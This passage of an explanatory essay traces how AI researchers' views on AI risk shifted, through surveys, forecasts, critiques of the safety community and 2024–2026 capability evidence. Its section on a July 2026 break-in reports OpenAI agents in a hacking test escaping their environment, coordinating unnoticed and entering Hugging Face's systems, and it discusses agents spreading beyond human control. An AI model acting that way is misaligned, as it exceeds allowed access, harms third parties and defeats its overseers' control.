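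The two groups' median estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, but their estimates of whether AGI would exist by 2100 were fairly close. Dividing each group's extinction median by its AGI median gives a rough estimate of how likely it thought extinction was if AGI came, about 0.5 percent for the superforecasters and 3.4 percent for the AI experts. Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, and the forecasts depended heavily on how AGI was defined. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour completely or change the world as profoundly, compared with 20 percent for the AI experts. On either definition, the groups differed much less about capability than about danger, so better models alone would not have settled their disagreement.

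Karger and colleagues thought the stalemate was puzzling if participants were patiently weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, since they would not live to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones. They also overestimated how much long-term risk other participants would see.

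This result limits how much of the shift can be explained by exposure to the arguments. More than half of Gates's interviewees accepted an argument during a friendly conversation, while tournament participants had to give numerical estimates that opponents could attack for months. Hearing the case may persuade researchers that it is reasonable without much changing how likely they think disaster is.

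### The cost of speaking

Some researchers may have been worried all along and said so publicly only once that became respectable. By the mid-2010s, senior colleagues had told Russell in private that they were worried.

In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger describes how the subject became disreputable. Before 2012 he did not expect to see human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field he concluded that their reasons were mainly "cultural and historical". Several rounds of hype had ended in disappointment, so most researchers worked on narrow tasks such as driving and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in copying human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as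 science fiction. Krueger recalls that nearly everyone he spoke to about it mocked him at first, and the White House press secretary still laughed at the question in the spring of 2023.

Krueger took part in these events as an advocate for AI safety, but researchers outside that cause remember the same atmosphere. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" among students.

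A simple model shows how what researchers say publicly could change quickly while their private opinions stayed the same. Suppose ten researchers are privately worried, and each will say so once a certain number of others have. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first researcher speaks, the second follows, and eventually all ten have spoken. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. The two groups are equally worried and differ only in one person's caution. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind in 1978.

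If AI researchers had become more willing to voice concerns they already held, their public statements should have changed more than their anonymous answers. That happened between August 2022 and October 2023. Hinton left Google and hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction, while the average answers about disaster in anonymous surveys fell or barely moved. Researchers had also misjudged their colleagues' views in 2022, so a few famous people speaking out could easily have changed their impression of which views were respectable.

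However, the signatories were a small fraction of the field, and they might have become more worried while the rest did not. Bengio described his own shift as a real change of mind. The social risk of speaking up also cannot easily explain the rise in concern between 2016 and 2022, because survey respondents answered anonymously both times.

### Who counts as a researcher

If newcomers alone raised the level of concern in the surveys, simple arithmetic shows how much more worried than the veterans they would need to have been. AI Impacts' target group was 1,634 people in 2016, and in 2022 it contacted about 4,271. Veterans of the 2016 group could therefore have been at most about 38 percent of the later one. Suppose their views had not changed, so that 3 percent of them still thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not. For the whole group to reach 9 percent, the share x among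 newcomers would have to satisfy

0.38 × 3 + 0.62 × x = 9

This gives x ≈ 13 percent, more than four times the veterans' figure. With fewer veterans, x would be closer to 9 percent, still three times their figure. Such a gap between generations is possible, since people who started after 2014 could have read Bostrom as students. But nobody has published the answers about danger broken down by year of entry, and in 2016 seniority did not predict when respondents expected HLMI.

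The growth of safety research could also raise the average level of concern in surveys. Field's respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, and the safety researchers, about ten people, averaged 1.57. The overall average was 3.13, but would have been about 3.3 without the safety researchers. As more safety researchers publish at the main conferences, surveys of those conferences will include more of them. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

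Turnover cannot explain the sudden change in the HLMI date in 2023, which came too quickly for the field's membership to have changed much.

### Money, advocacy and company interest

Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist then at Princeton, began studying the AI safety community with colleagues in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it large sums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The groups included effective altruists and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Ahmed and her colleagues examined four activities that they think hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imagined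 student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, goes to work on language models at a technology company, and then realises how much the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments.

Money can change what people work on without first changing their beliefs. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed says that some computer science professors used grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to take a term off teaching, and regarded the money as just another grant.

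The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, in November 2022 accidentally tested the idea that his money was keeping the concern alive. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew instead. This counts against the idea, but not conclusively, because other donors remained. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has spent more than $205 million on the subject since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

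One reply to Ahmed and colleagues is that the community responds to events as well as to its own ideas. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a text analysis, found that the community's discussions turned towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT, and that most authors wrote about the whole range of risks rather than splitting into camps. A community that only repeated its founding ideas would not have changed its emphasis this way. The finding still fits much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe, because a group can follow the news and interpret it through shared assumptions. Transformer itself warns that a community whose funders and researchers live, work and sometimes sleep together may mistake groupthink for truth.

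Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader criticism, tracing the ambition to build AGI to seven movements and, further back, to Anglo-American eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these look forward to a future in which technology transforms or surpasses humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper that traces this history. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test AGI for safety the way engineers test a system with a defined purpose.

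Torres, who belonged to these movements for ten years, told Hendrix that profit explains what most companies do but at most half of what the leading AI companies do. According to Torres, two of DeepMind's founders started it because they believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or destruction, and Google later bought it hoping to make money. Torres thinks hardly anyone would now be discussing AGI without these ideologies.

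Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label is useful for describing assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, but that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to colonise space. Brennan also points out that Torres and Gebru put Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, under the same heading as the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it would lead to deaths. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether people worry about AI more than climate change depends on whether they believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years, whatever their philosophy.

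Torres's account of the companies' founders is plausible, and it helps to explain why companies were trying to build AGI. It is less helpful about the timing, because the movements it describes were much older than GPT-3. It also does not fit the best-known converts. Hinton and Bengio gave reasons about learning, hardware and the speed of progress, which people can assess without any view on transhumanism. Gebru and Torres agree with the people they criticise that AGI could not be made safe in the usual way, and Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

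The companies' interests could have either encouraged or discouraged warnings. Transformer argues that executives describe their models as potentially catastrophic and then present themselves as the people who must build them first. Ng suspected something similar of the warnings of 2023. But an anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and a former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were much easier to publish than claims about its downsides. An employee of such a company would have had little to gain professionally from writing about danger, even while the chief executive was warning of it.

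### Where the explanations run together

Advocacy is difficult to separate from exposure to the arguments and the social risk of speaking up, because it works through both. Gates set out to change researchers' minds and introduced many of them to the arguments. The Center for AI Safety wrote the statement on extinction, which made it easier for others to speak. Without such advocacy, fewer researchers might have met the arguments or found others who agreed with them, but the quality of the arguments would have been the same.

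Exposure, advocacy and an influx of newcomers explain the rise in concern between 2016 and 2022 about equally well. Results from AI Impacts' 2022 panel could at least have isolated the effect of newcomers. To separate the effects of exposure and advocacy, a survey would also need to ask researchers where they first encountered the argument and who funded their work.

People can also change their forecasts because others have changed theirs. One tournament team cited Cotra's new forecast, the falling dates on Metaculus and AI Impacts' report that HLMI was about eight years closer than in 2016, though six of those years were just the time that had passed since then. The team suggested that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had studied the question for longer. A forecaster who followed that advice would have updated in the same months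 as someone astonished by PaLM, and the two would have looked the same in a survey.

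## 2024 to 2026: how the predictions of both sides have fared

In 2021 and 2022 both sides made testable predictions. Marcus expected deep learning to stall before it could reason dependably, while Branwen expected larger models to keep gaining abilities. LeCun thought machines would serve whatever goals people set, but Russell thought a capable machine could have reasons to resist them. By November 2026 there was plenty of evidence about what models could do and some about whether they would act independently. No catastrophe had happened, so claims about danger still rested mostly on opinion.

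### The predicted wall

The doubters' predictions have fared worst in mathematics. Minerva solved half of the MATH problems in 2022, and within three years the best systems were solving nearly all of them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, mention that an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a year later several systems had perfect scores. The olympiad sets only six problems a year, but they are new, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions. That makes the olympiad close to the test needed for the 2020 LessWrong post's prediction that bigger models would only sound as if they were reasoning.

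Claims about research mathematics need more caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the leading models superhuman at mathematics. It also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed, on the day the article went to press in November, to have used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. That claim is weak evidence until other mathematicians have checked the proof.

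The length of the tasks that models can finish is a broader measure. METR, a non-profit that began as the team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center, times skilled people on software tasks. It then works out a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was about an hour and a half in April 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

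These figures can be used to test LeCun's 2023 argument that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. He gave the probability of a correct answer as P = (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token and n is the number of tokens. If n counts minutes of human work instead, an 80 percent success rate at 90 minutes implies an error rate of about 0.25 percent a minute, and the same success rate at 186 minutes implies 0.12 percent. The formula still gives reason for caution about long jobs, because at 0.12 percent a model would finish a 40-hour project only about 6 percent of the time. But LeCun had concluded that language models could never become reliable, which would require the error rate to stop falling.

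Progress was again faster than forecasters expected. The institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, was surveying its panel when METR published the new figure. The median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos had come close with more than seven months left in the year. The experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters gave even odds that it would do so by 2028.

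Marcus's complaint that deep learning is unreliable has held up better than his prediction that it would hit a wall. A system that fails one three-hour task in five still needs someone to check its work. The tasks are also tidy, with clear marking schemes, and Mother Jones notes that AI's effects are sometimes harder to see in real-world data than in tests. But models can now complete longer tasks at the same success rate, so they have become more dependable at tasks of any given length, which Marcus did not expect from making networks larger.

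### How far today's systems depart from scaling

Networks became larger, but developers also changed how they train them. Under Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, a suitable network needed only more size and more varied data. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, the leading laboratories have heavily emphasized a further stage of training. In this stage, the model writes out its working for problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass certain tests. The program marks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make more likely the kind of working that led to right ones. Models also write far more working before they answer than Minerva did, and many can run code or look things up along the way.

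Branwen was therefore right that nobody would need a fundamentally different kind of network, and that spending much more on computation would produce better models. He was less right that predicting text would be enough. Marcus can point out that a program that runs code or checks a proof is a symbolic tool working beside a neural network, which is roughly what he recommended. But he expected the symbolic part to do the reasoning, and in these systems the network does most of it. The change also means that Bender and Koller's argument applies to few current models, since they limited it to models trained only on text, and a model that learns whether its program worked learns from more than the form of words.

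Many researchers still doubt that scaling will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to study the future of the field, and surveyed 475 more people. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76 percent of respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Of those surveyed, 67 percent were academics and 53 percent were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

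The respondents judged "current" methods while those methods were changing, so it is hard to say whether later systems have proved them wrong. Their answer also doesn't mean they doubted that AGI would come. In another survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51 percent said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 percent disagreed, though the question gave no date.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran an online survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 46 percent thought existing methods were or might be enough. Twenty-two percent thought AGI already existed, on a definition that required it to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks as well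 as a well-trained person. The sample is small, and people who answer a news site's questionnaire may be unusual, but some researchers in 2026 thought AGI already existed while others thought current methods could not produce it.

### AI that helps to build AI

Most of the new alarm concerns a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems will do it faster and produce still better systems. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, the loop runs without human help and the systems improve faster and faster.

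Whether the loop would explode depends on two numbers. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research r times faster than the one before. Suppose also that each new generation needs h times as much research as the last, because the easy discoveries run out. Generation k after the first then takes

12 × (h/r)ᵏ months

If r is 2 and the work gets no harder (h = 1), the first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and even an endless series would fit into two years. If h is also 2, every generation takes a year and progress does not accelerate. The real process has other limits, such as the supply of computers and the time experiments take. Nobody has good measurements of r or h.

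In November 2026 METR gave the public its first detailed outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up a leading laboratory. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work by four researchers with access to the company's data and staff. According to Infobae's Spanish-language account, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

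METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, again with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The extra speed seems to have come mainly from better methods, which is also relevant to Branwen's hypothesis. People were still directing the research and using the models mostly as assistants.

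The factor-of-two finding is uncertain because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate real improvement. METR also said the earlier period could have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because one person's faster coding does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

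Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access, and one of the report's authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

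The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has long warned about AI, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR is right, even people who took the loop seriously underestimated it.

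OpenAI published its own analysis within days. Mother Jones reports that it contained richer data than METR's and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. But employees found AI valuable enough to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. The two companies may differ, or the measures may be less similar than they look. Until someone explains the gap, the evidence supports the claim that AI is useful in AI research much better than the claim that it is causing runaway progress.

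### The break-in of July 2026

In 2019 LeCun and Russell had argued about a robot in a toy problem. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents left the environment OpenAI had set up for them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent here is a language model running in software that lets it take one action after another towards a goal. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until a week later. Other developers, including Anthropic, soon disclosed similar incidents.

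On 26 August, METR published a short investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI and METR described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent example of models putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted.

This is much stronger evidence for the agency claim than anything available in 2022. One of Gates's interviewees had thought GPT-3 too incoherent to pursue a plan, and Hadshar had found no public case of misaligned power-seeking outside a demonstration. Here hundreds of agents coordinated in a three-day attack and gained access to computers nobody had meant them to enter. If they were trying to get a better score, they also bear out Russell's point that a machine doesn't need a drive to dominate, since access would have helped them score well,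 much as pressing the button was useful for fetching coffee.

The incident does not show that the agents wanted freedom, or that they would have behaved the same way in ordinary work. OpenAI had asked them to hack, so it had supplied both the skill and much of the motive, but it had not asked them to attack another company. Their behaviour more closely resembles that of the boat-racing program, which found a way to score that its designers did not intend, than that of a machine defending its own existence.

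LeCun's view of safeguards fared less well than his view of drives. He had expected engineers to notice bad behaviour and correct it, but they corrected it only after an attack on another company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) says that the attack led OpenAI to pause parts of its development of new models. A safeguard that works this late is adequate only if everyone can survive the first serious failure.

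The agents acted largely on their own within a task that people had set, but they were not digital life, because they did not keep themselves going. OpenAI supplied their computers, had started the test and could shut it down. Dean Ball, who heads a group at OpenAI that studies long-term strategy, described a possible next stage in an essay that Axios summarises. "Self-sovereign" agents would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He presented this as a possibility, not as something anyone had observed. Hendrycks's argument about natural selection would be strongest in that case, because people would no longer decide which copies survived.

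### What researchers say about the danger

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, before the break-in, but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

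| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do all occupations | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from advances in AI, median probability | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| The same, mean probability | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

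AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The predicted dates moved closer again, though by less than in 2023. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because the middle respondents were again split between two round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. According to AI Impacts, one version had already produced a median of 10 percent in 2023. The mean rose by only two points. Concern seems to have increased somewhat, but the falling response rate makes a small change harder to trust.

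Researchers remained evenly divided on how fast AI should progress. Thirty-four percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent said faster progress would, and 29 percent preferred the current pace. They also continued to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI itself. Eighty-three percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites this alongside a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent, answering an open question, named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still name fraud or unemployment as their main concern.

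The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026 is smaller than the AI Impacts surveys, but it gives direct evidence that individuals raised their estimates, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters had also answered in the summer of 2025. Among them, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, on a scale where 8 corresponds to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Most people moved by less than a point. The estimates are of AI's importance, not its harm, and 57.5 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

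The panel's dates for AGI are late because its definition is strict. A system on sale to the public has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least nine tenths of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by that year. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given about a 20 percent chance by 2050. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but superforecasters, who had been the most skeptical group, seem to have raised their forecasts of AI capability considerably.

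A study by MIT produced higher estimates of the chance of disaster, mostly because it counted less severe events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the highest figure as 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The study counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so these estimates aren't comparable to a 10 percent chance of extinction.

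### A divide between companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Twenty named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make the other risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

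The sample was not meant to represent the field. The team invited 182 people, found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, professional contacts and earlier participants, and 25 agreed. People who study self-improving AI are more likely to take the possibility seriously. Field devised the categories alone, and for some of the counts the team used Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, to sort the transcripts.

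Eleven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies or had recently done so, and those still there mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics more often expected large obstacles. Many on both sides expected models to learn to run experiments before they learned which ideas were worth testing. One student argued that this judgement is especially hard to train because most research ideas are mediocre and valuable ones are rare.

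Each group had an explanation for the other's opinion. Researchers at the companies said they had seen confident objections proved false for several years. They also said that managers encouraged them to discuss such scenarios, whereas an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors and that believers choose to work there. Both accounts are plausible, and together they suggest that the social risk of expressing concern, which had fallen sharply in public by 2023, had not fallen equally everywhere.

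### Alarm and dissent in late 2026

After the break-in, people inside the companies became more outspoken. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, saying the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Insider.gr reports that the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams responded that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In the Cybernews survey, 30 percent of respondents found it very plausible, and another 33 percent somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

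Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in November that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In 2022 she had given transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030. Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which collected these statements, calls such short timescales an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, and notes that their circle is small. Cotra and Christiano had also already been worried for years. Cotra said that the debate most needed far more concrete evidence.

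The critics Mother Jones describes agree that the models are impressive. They argue that recent gains came with enormous growth in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and that skill at AI research need not lead to unlimited power over the world. This position is more modest than the doubts of the 2010s, since it accepts much of the claim about capabilities and disputes how quickly danger would follow.

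LeCun and Marcus have conceded less. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models of the kind he proposed in 2022. He still thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Their success at mathematics and programming is some evidence against this view, since both involve planning, but neither requires the knowledge of the physical world that he considers essential. It is too early to judge his alternative by its results. Marcus still denies that these systems amount to AGI, and the need to check their work gives some support to this. But he signed the pause letter in 2023 because he feared what people would do with unreliable machines, and a system can break into a company's computers without being generally intelligent.
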